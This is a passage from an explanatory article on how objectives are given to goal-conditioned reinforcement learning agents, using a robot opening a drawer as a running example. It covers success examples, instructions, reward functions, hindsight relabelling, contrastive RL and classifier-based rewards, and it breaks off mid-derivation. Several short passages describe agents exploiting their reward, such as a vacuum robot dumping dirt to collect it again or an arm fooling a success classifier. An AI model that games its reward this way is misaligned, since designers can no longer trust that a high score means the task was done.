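# Specifying Objectives for AI Systems by Example Outcomes, Instructions or Reward Functions

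## What are the three ways of giving an AI system an objective?

An AI system that acts, such as a robot arm or a program that operates a computer, needs to be told what to achieve. People can do this in three main ways: show it what the world looks like when the task is done (example outcomes), describe the task in ordinary language (an instruction), or write a formula that scores its behaviour (a reward function). Whatever they supply is called the *specification*, and what they actually want is the *intended goal*. A specification conveys only part of the intended goal, and each method leaves out different things.

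### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error. The program is called the *agent*, and everything it acts on is called the *environment*. At each moment the environment is in some *state*. For a robot arm in a kitchen, the state includes the angles of the arm's joints and the position of every drawer and cup. The agent picks an *action*, such as a small turn of each joint, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Today the policy is usually a neural network. A robot rarely has access to the full state, so it works from *observations*, typically camera images, which can miss things such as objects behind a cabinet.

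After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, and the reward function R(s, a) is the rule that calculates it. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker policy scores slightly higher. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and a robot arm would gain nothing by reaching for a handle. If a robot acts ten times a second and γ is 0.95, a reward ten seconds away is worth about 0.6 per cent of an immediate one, so slow tasks barely count towards the objective. Because chance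 affects what happens after each action, training maximises the *expected* return, which is the average over many attempts.

### One task, written four ways

Opening the middle drawer of a cabinet with three stacked drawers is a common task for robot arms in robotics research. "Open the middle drawer of the cabinet" is one of the ten instructions in LIBERO-Goal, a standard set of simulated household tasks. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists all ten. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet as a test case.

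*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for a common task in robotics research, treats the intended goal as a set of acceptable states. If the goal is to open the middle drawer, the set includes every state in which that drawer is open, wherever the cup on the counter is. The robot receives only a specification derived from the set, such as a picture, a sentence or a list of formal conditions, while the experimenters use the set itself to judge the result. That is easy in a simulator but may be impossible in a real kitchen, which would leave the experimenters with only the specification to judge by.

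The shortest specification is a photograph of the cabinet with its middle drawer open. The photograph represents one *goal state*, and *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains a policy π(a|s, g) that takes the goal g as a second input. In the simplest version, as Murphy describes it, the reward is 1 if the current state is the goal state and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write a description of the drawer, and the same policy can later take a photograph of an open bottom drawer as its goal. But two camera images almost never match exactly, so a practical system needs some measure of similarity, which determines how much a misplaced cup matters relative to an open drawer.

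The user can instead provide several photographs of the cabinet, all with the middle drawer open, but by different amounts, in different light and with the cup in different places. These are *success examples*. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, call the resulting problem *example-based control*. The aim is to find the policy that maximises the probability of solving the task at some future step, given only samples of states that solve it. One common approach is to train a *success classifier*, a model that estimates the probability that a given state solves the task, and use its output as the reward. With a single success example, the problem becomes goal-conditioned reinforcement learning again. Variation across several examples gives the learner some grounds for treating the cup and the light as irrelevant.

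A success example for the drawer task shows only the drawer standing open. A *demonstration*, which is easily confused with it, records someone (or the robot under remote control) reaching for the handle, gripping it and pulling, with the action at every step. Learning from demonstrations is called imitation learning. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) explains that with success examples, the expert has to show what the outcome is but not how to reach it. That makes examples much easier to collect. A person with two arms can open the drawer to make an example for a robot that has one. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) points out that the user can even be bad at the task, as long as they can look back and pick out the few moments when they happened to solve it. However, success examples carry no information about method, so a robot that yanks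 the drawer open can match them as well as one that slides it gently.

The third form is an instruction, here the sentence "open the middle drawer". In the notation of *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022), an instruction describes a set of states, and the agent succeeds when it reaches any one of them. Similarly, *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) notes that most goal-conditioned methods represent a goal as a particular state, whereas language represents it as a constraint that many states can meet. The sentence therefore places no condition on the cup, which is an advantage over the single photograph. But something has to connect the words to states, and in simulators a programmer usually does this by hand. A scene file in *LIBERO* (2023), the benchmark behind LIBERO-Goal, contains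 both the English sentence "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it" and a formal goal that begins with the condition `Open wooden_cabinet_1_top_region`. As *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes, a checker tests such conditions against the simulator's state after every control step. The robot receives the sentence, but the formal condition determines whether it has succeeded. Outside a simulator, a *learned judge*, a model that scores behaviour against the instruction, often has to replace the checker.

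The last form is a formula. Let x be the distance, in millimetres, that the middle drawer has slid out of the cabinet:

R = 1 if x ≥ 54, and R = 0 otherwise.

The 54 millimetres is Luo and colleagues' threshold for success, and other researchers use different ones. *ManiSkill* (2021), another simulated benchmark, requires the drawer to reach 90 per cent of its range and then stay still for a while, but lets the robot open it in any way. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) requires the drawer to be fully extended. So the word "open", which seems clear in conversation, corresponds to at least three different formulas, and anyone who writes a reward has to choose one.

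A reward this bare is also hard to learn from, because an untrained arm may flail for a very long time before it opens anything and so receives nothing but zeros. Working rewards are longer. The one for opening a drawer in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), which concerns a wheeled robot with an arm, has ten terms:

- It pays for moving the gripper closer to the handle, for grasping the correct handle, for moving the drawer towards its target of 45 centimetres while holding on, for letting go once the drawer is open, and for bringing the arm back towards its resting position.
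- It pays 2.5 points for success, which means that the drawer is within 5 centimetres of the target, the gripper is empty and the arm is back near rest.
- It deducts a point for picking the wrong object or handle, for losing the grip, and for leaving a set area in front of the drawer, plus a small charge for driving the base around.

Only the 2.5-point term rewards finishing the task. Most of the others encode advice about how to do it, and each is another way the formula can differ from what the designer intended.

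*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests studying goals as linguists study sentences, separating form from meaning so that one can ask whether two forms mean the same thing. The four forms of the drawer task are close in meaning but not equivalent. A state with the drawer 30 millimetres out arguably satisfies the sentence, but it fails the formula. Whether it satisfies the photographs depends on which photographs the user took.

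### The specification and the goal the agent learns

During training, each of these specifications serves as a *success metric*, a quantity used to score behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The resulting policy's actions tend to bring about certain states of the world, called the agent's *target states*. Because the specification does not pass directly into the agent as its goal, these target states may differ from the ones the designer had in mind.

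Suppose that the robot trains with the drawer formula, on cabinets where the middle drawer always has the only brass handle. The success metric is the number that the formula returns. The target state could be "middle drawer open" or "brass-handled drawer open", and since the two earn identical scores on every training cabinet, the scores cannot settle which one the policy has learned. After training, the robot can run without anything calculating the reward at all, and from then on only the learned policy matters. (An agent that keeps learning after release is a partial exception, because new scores can still correct it.)

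A photograph or sentence usually both helps define the score in training and serves as an input to the finished policy, so the user can ask for a different drawer next week without retraining. A fixed reward formula doesn't allow this. But changing the request works only if the policy responds to the right parts of the input. A network that responds to the word "drawer" but ignores "middle" will act on any instruction about drawers and carry out many of them wrongly.

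A network *pursues* a goal if it ends up in the same kind of state from many different starting positions and finds another route when something is in the way. The word describes this behaviour and implies nothing about desires.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of an agent that can reach many goals is usually traced to Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). The paper presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running, and found that what the agent learned about one goal carried over to others. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a 2011 system called HORDE learned a separate estimate of future reward for each goal, and in 2015 a single network that takes the goal as an input replaced these separate estimates.

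Success examples became a distinct method in robot learning from about 2018. Fu and colleagues turned to them because rewards are hard to write when the robot sees only camera images, and full demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect. Some researchers had resorted to motion capture just to compute rewards. Others had already trained classifiers to distinguish desired states from undesired ones, but Fu and colleagues doubted that using such a classifier directly as a reward would produce the intended behaviour.

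The starting point of instruction following is less clear. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU carried out typed English commands in a simulated world of blocks, long before anyone combined language with the learning methods described above.

Reward functions are as old as reinforcement learning. The strongest claim for them is Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* of 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, quotes it as holding that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward.

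### Ambiguity, misgeneralization and manipulability

The methods can be compared on three criteria. *Ambiguity* means that the specification fits several different goals, so something else must decide between them. The photograph of the open middle drawer also shows a cup to the left of the cabinet, and the picture doesn't show whether the robot should put the cup there too. Batra and colleagues also note the opposite problem, that an object outside the picture could be anywhere.

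*Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, the robot trained on brass-handled middle drawers smoothly opens the top drawer in a kitchen where the brass handle is on that drawer. If the arm fumbled instead, that would be a more ordinary failure, because the definition requires competence. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training.

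*Manipulability* is how easily the agent or somebody else can make the specification diverge from the intended goal. The agent may use *exploitation*, finding behaviour that scores well without achieving what the designer wanted. Fu and colleagues repeat the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner robot that earns reward for picking up dirt, and so could dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again. An outsider may use *tampering*, altering the specification itself. In the drawer task, the robot might open the upper drawer because a learned judge gives that a high score too, or a visitor might swap the goal photograph for one of the bottom drawer.

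These failures can look identical, since in each case the robot opens the wrong drawer. Scoring the behaviour with the original specification distinguishes some of them. If the formula returns 0 for the open top drawer and a competent robot opens it anyway, the policy has learned the wrong goal. If a learned judge gives the open top drawer a high score, the specification is at fault, and more training against the same judge may well make the behaviour more common.

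## How does an agent learn to reach a single goal state?

Suppose the robot has one photograph of the cabinet with the middle drawer open, and has to learn a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s, g). Each attempt, or *episode*, begins with a starting state and a goal, which a program usually picks at random. The policy then chooses actions until time runs out. A *replay buffer* stores the state, action, goal, reward and next state from every step. Training draws records from the buffer and uses them to improve two networks, the policy and a *critic*. The critic estimates Q(s, a, g), the expected return after taking action a in state s while pursuing goal g, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated returns.

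Because exact matches are so rare, the usual reward allows some slack. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, give the standard form, which in slightly different notation is:

r = 0 if ‖m(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and r = −1 otherwise.

Here s′ is the state after the action, m(s′) is the part of that state the goal concerns (for the drawer, how far it has slid out), and ε is the tolerance. The agent loses a point for each step it is not at the goal, so the policy that reaches the goal fastest scores best.

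Early in training, this reward is as uninformative as the bare drawer formula, because the arm receives −1 at every step whatever it does. The critic learns to assign the same low value to every action, so it can't train the policy to reach for the handle rather than knock over the cup.

### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a toy task. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will practically never hit the target. Rewarding it for visiting new strings doesn't help much, because there are too many to visit.

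Their solution, *hindsight relabelling*, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Take a four-bit string that starts at 0000, with 1111 as the goal. The agent makes four flips and ends at 1010:

| Step | Bit flipped | New string | Reward for goal 1111 | Reward for goal 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | second | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | third | 1110 | −1 | −1 |
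| 4 | second | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

The program stores the episode as it happened, with four rewards of −1, and a copy in which the goal is 1010 and the last step earns 0. From the copy, the critic can learn that flipping the second bit of 1110 achieves 1010. Further updates pass this value back to earlier steps. The episode took four steps to reach 1010 when two would have been enough, but training uses individual steps, so the agent can learn the shorter route from other episodes.

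A record stays accurate when its goal is changed, because the goal affected which bits the agent chose to flip but not what flipping a bit does. But the learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Because the goal is an input to the network, practice at reaching 1010 also improves the network's estimates for 1111, so the agent can learn to reach goals it has never reached by accident.

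Andrychowicz and colleagues found in 2017 that a standard Q-learning network could solve the task with up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. The arm learned none of the three tasks without relabelling, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it. It also learned faster when trained on many goals, even when the experimenters cared about only one.

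However, the arm learned best with four or eight relabelled copies of each record, and did worse with more. Vazaios (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, after adding relabelling to AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The agent had little to learn from when there were too few relabelled samples, but it forgot past experience and became less stable when there were too many.

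*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes relabelling as still the standard technique. Relabelling assumes that each state achieves exactly one goal and that a program can identify that goal. These assumptions hold for bit strings and box positions, but not for a goal such as washing the dishes, which many different states satisfy. Relabelling also fails in Craftax, a video game that generates a new world for every episode, because the agent never sees the same screen twice and so cannot use a past screen as a goal. Matthews and colleagues instead wrote 512 conditions, such as holding a stone pickaxe, and trained one network to output values for all of them at once. This ran 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal, and 264 times faster than relabelling every record 512 times. The network did worse on some easy goals,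 apparently because it had to divide its capacity among all 512. Using it to teach an ordinary goal-conditioned network solved that problem.

### Predicting which states will follow

The tolerance ε gets round a mathematical difficulty. When positions vary continuously and there is some randomness, the probability of landing exactly on the goal is zero, so an exact-match reward gives every policy the same value. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, start from a different quantity, which is how likely the agent is to be at the goal at some point in the discounted future:

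p⁺(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × [p₁(g) + γp₂(g) + γ²p₃(g) + …]

In this formula, pₖ(g) is the probability density of being at g exactly k steps after taking action a in state s. A density is probability per unit of space, so it can be above zero at a single point. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. With γ = 0.99, the next step has a weight of 1 per cent and the average look-ahead is 100 steps.

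Estimating a density over camera images directly is very hard, so C-learning trains a classifier to answer an easier question. The classifier receives a state, an action and a second state. In half of the examples, the second state comes from later in the same recording, at a randomly chosen gap that is more often short than long. In the other half, it comes from a random point anywhere in the data. The classifier outputs C, its estimate of the probability that the second state really did follow. If p(g) is how common g is in the data overall, an ideal classifier gives

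C = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p), and therefore p⁺ / p = C / (1 − C).

Suppose the gripper is holding the handle of the middle drawer. If C is 0.8 for "pull" and the photograph of the open drawer, that state is four times as likely to follow pulling as to turn up in a random draw. If C is 0.2 for "let go", it is only a quarter as likely to follow letting go, so the policy should pull. Comparing the two actions doesn't require an estimate of p(g), because p(g) is the same for both.

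This simple version needs recordings made by the current policy. To reuse older recordings, C-learning writes the chance of reaching g later as a term for reaching it on the next step plus γ times the chance of reaching it from the resulting state. The classifier's own estimate for that state supplies the second chance.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the same idea. Its method, *contrastive reinforcement learning*, splits the classifier into two networks. One turns the state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and the other turns the goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The score is their inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Training raises the score for states that really followed and lowers it for random ones. A perfectly trained score equals log(p⁺/p), so the policy again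 chooses the action with the highest score. The states that really followed are the ones hindsight relabelling would use as goals, so the paper treats relabelling as a complete learning algorithm instead of an addition to one.

The score is approximate, partly because the buffer mixes attempts at many different goals. It reflects where the agent tends to end up overall, which only roughly matches where it would end up if it were trying to reach g. The method still worked well from camera images. On two tasks, pushing a puck and moving an object between bins, it succeeded less than half the time, but the earlier methods in the comparison made no progress. In a separate pushing test, success fell from 75 per cent with a fixed camera to about 35 per cent with a camera that followed the robot's hand.

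### Planning towards a goal image

An agent can also use a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action, to search for suitable actions once it is given the goal photograph. It then doesn't need a policy trained to reach goals. Recent systems such as *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and *LeWorldModel* (2026) predict an *encoding* of the future image, a list of numbers that summarises it, rather than every pixel.

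Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, describe how LeWorldModel plans in Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position:

1. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into lists of 192 numbers, z₁ and z_g.
2. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences at random.
3. Starting from z₁, the world model predicts the encoding ẑ that each sequence would lead to.
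4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, ‖ẑ − z_g‖², which is the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the goal's.
5. It draws new candidates that resemble the cheapest ones, and repeats this for 30 rounds.
6. The agent begins to carry out the best sequence, and the planner starts again from a new image.

*V-JEPA 2* follows much the same steps on a real robot arm. It sums absolute differences instead of squared ones, and the arm takes only one action before replanning. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) scales up the predictor with data from several types of robot. According to *H-JEPA* (2026), these systems differ mainly in where the encoder comes from. Some use one already trained on images or video, and others train the encoder and predictor together.

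Success rates in simulation are high. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98 per cent on Push-T, 100 per cent on a simple navigation task and 87 per cent on moving a cube. Results can depend on which test episodes are used. Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced LeWorldModel's published 96 per cent on Push-T with the original episodes, but got 85 to 87 per cent with others. The tasks are also short, since each goal image in that test comes from only 25 steps ahead in a recording. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) lists the goal image as a limitation, because people can describe many real tasks more naturally in words and the image may contain information that nobody would have in practice.

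### The reward that remains

None of these methods requires the user to write a reward function for the drawer. But each still needs a way to determine how close to the goal is close enough and which differences count, and that amounts to a reward.

In their 2017 robot experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the object ended within 7 centimetres of the target for pushing and lifting, or within 20 centimetres for sliding. The objects were 5 centimetres wide, so a box could end up entirely beside its target and still count as a success. The goal specified only the object's position, so a box lying on the wrong side would also count.

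Hindsight Experience Replay also tested replacing the tolerance with a reward that grows as the box gets closer to the goal. The goal stayed the same, but the arm now failed all three tasks, with and without relabelling, even though the new reward seems more informative. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, probably because its first clumsy pushes tended to move the box the wrong way and lowered its reward.

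Contrastive reinforcement learning needs no distance measure or tolerance in training, because its implicit reward is the probability of reaching the goal on the next step. Eysenbach and colleagues count this as an advantage. Someone still has to choose γ, which determines how much less reaching the goal later counts, and decide what the goal includes. In one of their mazes, the goal was the walking robot's horizontal position, so it could be in any posture. Experimenters also still need a tolerance to measure success.

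With a world model, the encoder determines the reward, and its priorities are harder to see. Bhosikar and colleagues measured them for Push-T by moving one object at a time. Shifting the block by a pixel changed the encoding about three times as much as shifting the disc by a pixel. Nobody chose that ratio, which emerged from training the model to predict. It happens to suit Push-T, where success depends on the block, but an encoder that was more sensitive to the cup than to the drawer would direct the robot to the cup. The distances also level off. Once the block is 32 pixels out of place, the encoding is already 88 per cent as far from the goal's as that of an unrelated scene, so the cost gives the planner little guidance from far away. (The planner's dependence on one image also gives attackers an opening.)

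Some researchers now shape these distances deliberately. Liu and colleagues train the encoder to track physical positions and movement, which improved planning on all four of their tasks. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) instead makes distances between encodings approximate the value of a state for reaching the goal, according to *VJEPA* (2026). By that measure, a jammed drawer could count as far from the goal even if it looks nearly open.

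### Results in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent progress comes from larger networks. Reinforcement learning for robots has generally used networks of two to five layers, while language models have hundreds. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, without demonstrations or hand-written rewards. Agents with up to 64 layers spent two to five times as long near the goal as agents with four layers in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as long in large mazes and over 50 times as long in simulated humanoid tasks.

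The improvement often came in jumps as layers were added. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, a humanoid with 256 layers vaulted over the wall. One reason may be that deeper critics rate positions more accurately. For a simulated four-legged robot, the four-layer critic rated positions roughly by straight-line distance to the goal, even through a wall, whereas the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the route around it. Depth also helped the agent combine short trips into longer ones that it had never practised. However, Wang and colleagues found little benefit when the agent had to learn from a fixed set of recordings instead of collecting its own.

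*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) proposes a different way to present the goal to the policy, describing it by the number of steps needed to reach it from every other state. The paper proves that this description contains enough information for an optimal policy and ignores irrelevant noise in the observation. In practice, a network learns an approximation. On 13 tasks from OGBench, a standard benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed recordings, average success rose from 34 per cent with the raw goal to 41 per cent with the new representation. Success on one task with two cubes rose from 35 to 60 per cent. No method solved the giant maze. On two puzzles with camera images, the new representation scored zero while the raw image scored 22 and 65 per cent, probably because the network had to process the goal separately from the current view.

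*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) directly tested whether a better description of the goal improves control. The study used OGBench mazes, where a program can calculate the exact distances that Park and colleagues' network approximates. In nine comparisons, exact distances did better than learned ones twice, did worse once and made no clear difference six times. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the success rate was 32 per cent with the learned description, 30 per cent with exact distances and 32 per cent with random numbers that only identified each goal.

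Describing the robot's own position differently had a much larger effect. When Sakib and colleagues added waves of different lengths, calculated from the robot's coordinates, success in the same maze rose from 32 to 84 per cent. The policy had apparently struggled to tell nearby positions apart. The learned goal description added about a further 13 percentage points. The position features did not help in manipulation tasks. The goal descriptions were tested only in mazes with known coordinates, so the results do not show how much they help with cubes, where Park and colleagues saw some of their largest gains.

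*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures for agents that collect their own experience. In this method, the agent receives the goal's direction and distance from it, measured in the critic's learned encoding, instead of the goal's raw coordinates. This input depends on the agent's position as well as the goal, unlike the descriptions in the maze test. During training, the agent also heads for intermediate points it has visited before. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent entered the goal region at least once, and the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spent there.

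| Task | Success, contrastive RL | Success, direction-conditioned | Steps at goal, contrastive RL | Steps at goal, direction-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze Big | 18.3% | 29.9% | 89 | 115 |
| AntMaze Hardest | 12.2% | 16.1% | 48 | 63 |
| Ant U-Maze | 40.8% | 55.0% | 261 | 238 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0 | 4 |
| AntPush | 45.6% | 42.7% | 143 | 182 |
| PusherEasy | 4.4% | 55.4% | 26 | 298 |
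| PusherHard | 28.8% | 47.7% | 126 | 281 |
| PusherHard Far | 12.5% | 47.4% | 48 | 261 |
| AntSoccer | 22.6% | 12.9% | 76 | 42 |

Each figure averages five training runs, and the runs sometimes vary widely. Contrastive RL's 28.8 per cent on PusherHard, for example, has an uncertainty of 32 points either way. The two measures can also rank the methods differently. In Ant U-Maze, the direction-conditioned agent reached the goal more often but spent less time there, so the better method depends on whether the robot has to stay at the goal. Both methods used networks of the benchmark's usual depth, which helps explain their low scores in the humanoid maze, where Wang and colleagues needed far deeper networks.

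## How does an agent learn from a set of successful outcomes?

A set of success examples doesn't give the robot a single state to reach, as a goal photograph does, so the robot has to judge whether a state it has never seen also counts as a success. Some researchers train a classifier to recognize success and use its output as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Others train the critic directly on the examples, without a reward.

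### Why a classifier trained only once fails

Training a classifier to recognize an open drawer takes images of failure as well as success, and the user has supplied only successes. Failures are easy to collect by having the robot move at random. Fu and colleagues used this method as their baseline. They trained a network to distinguish success examples from an equal number of states that a random policy had visited, then used its output as the reward.

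But a flailing arm visits only a few of the states that a trained arm can reach. In unfamiliar states the classifier's output is little better than a guess, and reinforcement learning searches for states where the output is high, so it tends to find states with wrongly high scores. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm moved in an odd way that the training failures did not include, and the classifier's success probability reached 1.0 although the arm had not completed the task.

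Fu and colleagues' method, *variational inverse control with events* (VICE), keeps retraining the classifier on whatever the policy is currently doing:

1. The current policy controls the robot, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The classifier trains on the success examples with the label 1 and on the recorded states with the label 0.
3. The policy trains with the updated classifier as its reward, and the cycle starts again.

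If the classifier wrongly classifies a position as a success, that position is labeled 0 in the next round, and the reward for it falls. The user doesn't need to collect any examples of failure.

Under this labelling, once the policy starts to open the drawer, its images of open drawers also get the label 0, while the user's keep the label 1. If the two kinds of image are equally common and look alike, the classifier's best output is one half for both. That is still well above its output for a closed drawer, so the policy still earns a higher reward for opening it. Singh describes this as the end point of training, when the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's states from the user's.

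In VICE, the classifier has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = f(s, a) / (f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Only f is learned, because π(a|s), the policy's own probability of choosing the action, is already known. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The first term rewards states and actions that resemble success, and the second rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore.

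VICE treats success as an event that has some probability at each step, and the user can choose how often the event should happen. Under the "any" setting, the agent tries to make it happen at least once in an episode, which suits opening a drawer. Under "all", the agent tries to make it happen at every step, which suits balancing or holding a door. Fu and colleagues compared the settings on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. At its nearest point, the block was 0.25 from the target under "any" and 0.36 under "all", though results varied a lot between runs.

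They then compared VICE with the offline classifier and with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. For the "all" setting, the table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Offline classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
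| Pushing, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal and made almost no progress with the offline classifier. More surprisingly, VICE did better than the true signal on two of the tasks, probably because the true signal stays at 0 until the robot reaches the goal region, whereas the classifier's output rises as states begin to look like the examples. Of these two results, the one for pushing is more reliable, because the four-legged robot's results with the true signal varied widely.

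For pushing, Fu and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand:

R = −0.2 × (distance from block to arm) − (distance from block to goal)

VICE did about as well as this formula, which requires the block's exact position. But VICE needed 10,000 images of success, far more than most people would be willing to collect for one task.

### Asking a person about a few states

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), by Singh, Yang and colleagues, reduced this number enough to train real robots. Its method, VICE-RAQ, begins with about 80 success images. From time to time, the program picks an image from the robot's experience that the classifier rates as a likely success, and asks the user whether it is one. The answer either adds a success example or corrects the classifier where it was about to reward a failure. According to Singh, 25 to 75 answers were enough,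 with one to four hours of practice on the robot, so the user didn't have to label every image, which would amount to supplying the reward by hand.

The robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster in just over an hour, with 25 questions. It also learned to drape a cloth over a box without creasing it, which is hard to describe in a formula. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for moving its gripper towards the right final position, it moved the gripper there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

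In another task, the robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. It chose different slots depending on where the book started, and usually picked the nearest. A goal photograph of one filled slot would have ruled out the others, even when they were easier to reach.

### Learning a new task from five images

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, cut the number of examples further by training on many related tasks in advance. For each earlier task they had images of both success and failure. The program looks for initial network weights θ that a single adjustment can turn into a good classifier for any one of these tasks:

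θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; five success images)

L measures the classifier's error on the five images, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the size of the step. The program tests the adjusted weights θ′ on other images from the same task, including failures, and changes θ to reduce the errors. After many rounds over many tasks, the user can show five successes of a new task and get a classifier for it. The user does not need to provide failures, because the network has learned from earlier tasks what failures tend to look like.

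For arranging objects on a table, the earlier data covered 122 tasks, with roughly 25 successes and 45 failures each. The arm's position was random in every image, so the classifier could learn to ignore it. For shaping a simulated rope, Xie and colleagues varied the rope's colour and its place on the table within each task, so the network learned that only the shape mattered. The designer still decides what is irrelevant, but only once for a whole family of tasks, when choosing the training data.

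They tested the classifiers in three settings. In a simulated first-person environment, the agent found the right object in 78 per cent of trials, against 33 per cent when it compared images pixel by pixel and 44 per cent when it compared learned encodings. In the rope tasks, the median error was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixel comparison and 0.16 with a reward calculated from the rope's true position. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, the classifier also did better than the other two measures, but it often made mistakes when there were extra objects on the table.

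In most of the rope tasks that went badly, the policy had earned a high reward from the classifier, so the fault was in the classifier rather than the learning algorithm. Xie and colleagues tried to limit such errors by giving no reward unless the classifier was confident. But their classifier stays fixed while the policy learns, so it still has the weakness that VICE addresses, and they suggest combining their method with VICE.

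### Learning future success directly

A classifier that scores only the current state needs a separate critic to learn which actions lead to high-scoring states. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach et al.) introduced *recursive classification of examples*, which replaces both networks with one classifier, C(s, a), trained to predict whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later.

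Let e = 1 mean that the task is solved, so that p(e = 1|s) is the probability that state s solves it. The quantity to maximise is

F(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …]

where pₖ is the probability that the task is solved k steps after the agent takes action a in state s. The paper calls F the probability of solving the task at a future step, with the same weights as in C-learning. With γ = 0.99, a robot that will open the drawer in 70 steps and keep it open has F ≈ 0.49. If the drawer slides shut again after one step, F is only about 0.005. The objective therefore rewards opening the drawer soon and leaving it open, which is closer to VICE's "all" setting than to "any".

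**The classifier ratio.** Imagine two collections of state-action pairs: pairs that led to success, and pairs drawn at random from everything the robot has done. Write p(s, a) for how common a pair is in the robot's data. If each collection gets the right weight in training, the first contributes F(s, a) × p(s, a) and the second contributes p(s, a). An ideal classifier outputs the first collection's share of the total:

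C = F × p(s, a) / (F × p(s, a) + p(s, a)) = F / (F + 1), so C / (1 − C) = F.

For example, if C is 0.2 for pulling the handle, the probability of future success is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The weights here make this ratio a probability, whereas in C-learning it was only a relative likelihood.

**The loss.** Training this classifier in the usual way would mean maximising the average of

F log C + log(1 − C)

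over the robot's data. But F is the unknown quantity, and the success examples include no earlier actions from which to estimate it. The derivation gets round this by splitting F, much as C-learning does, into success now and success later:

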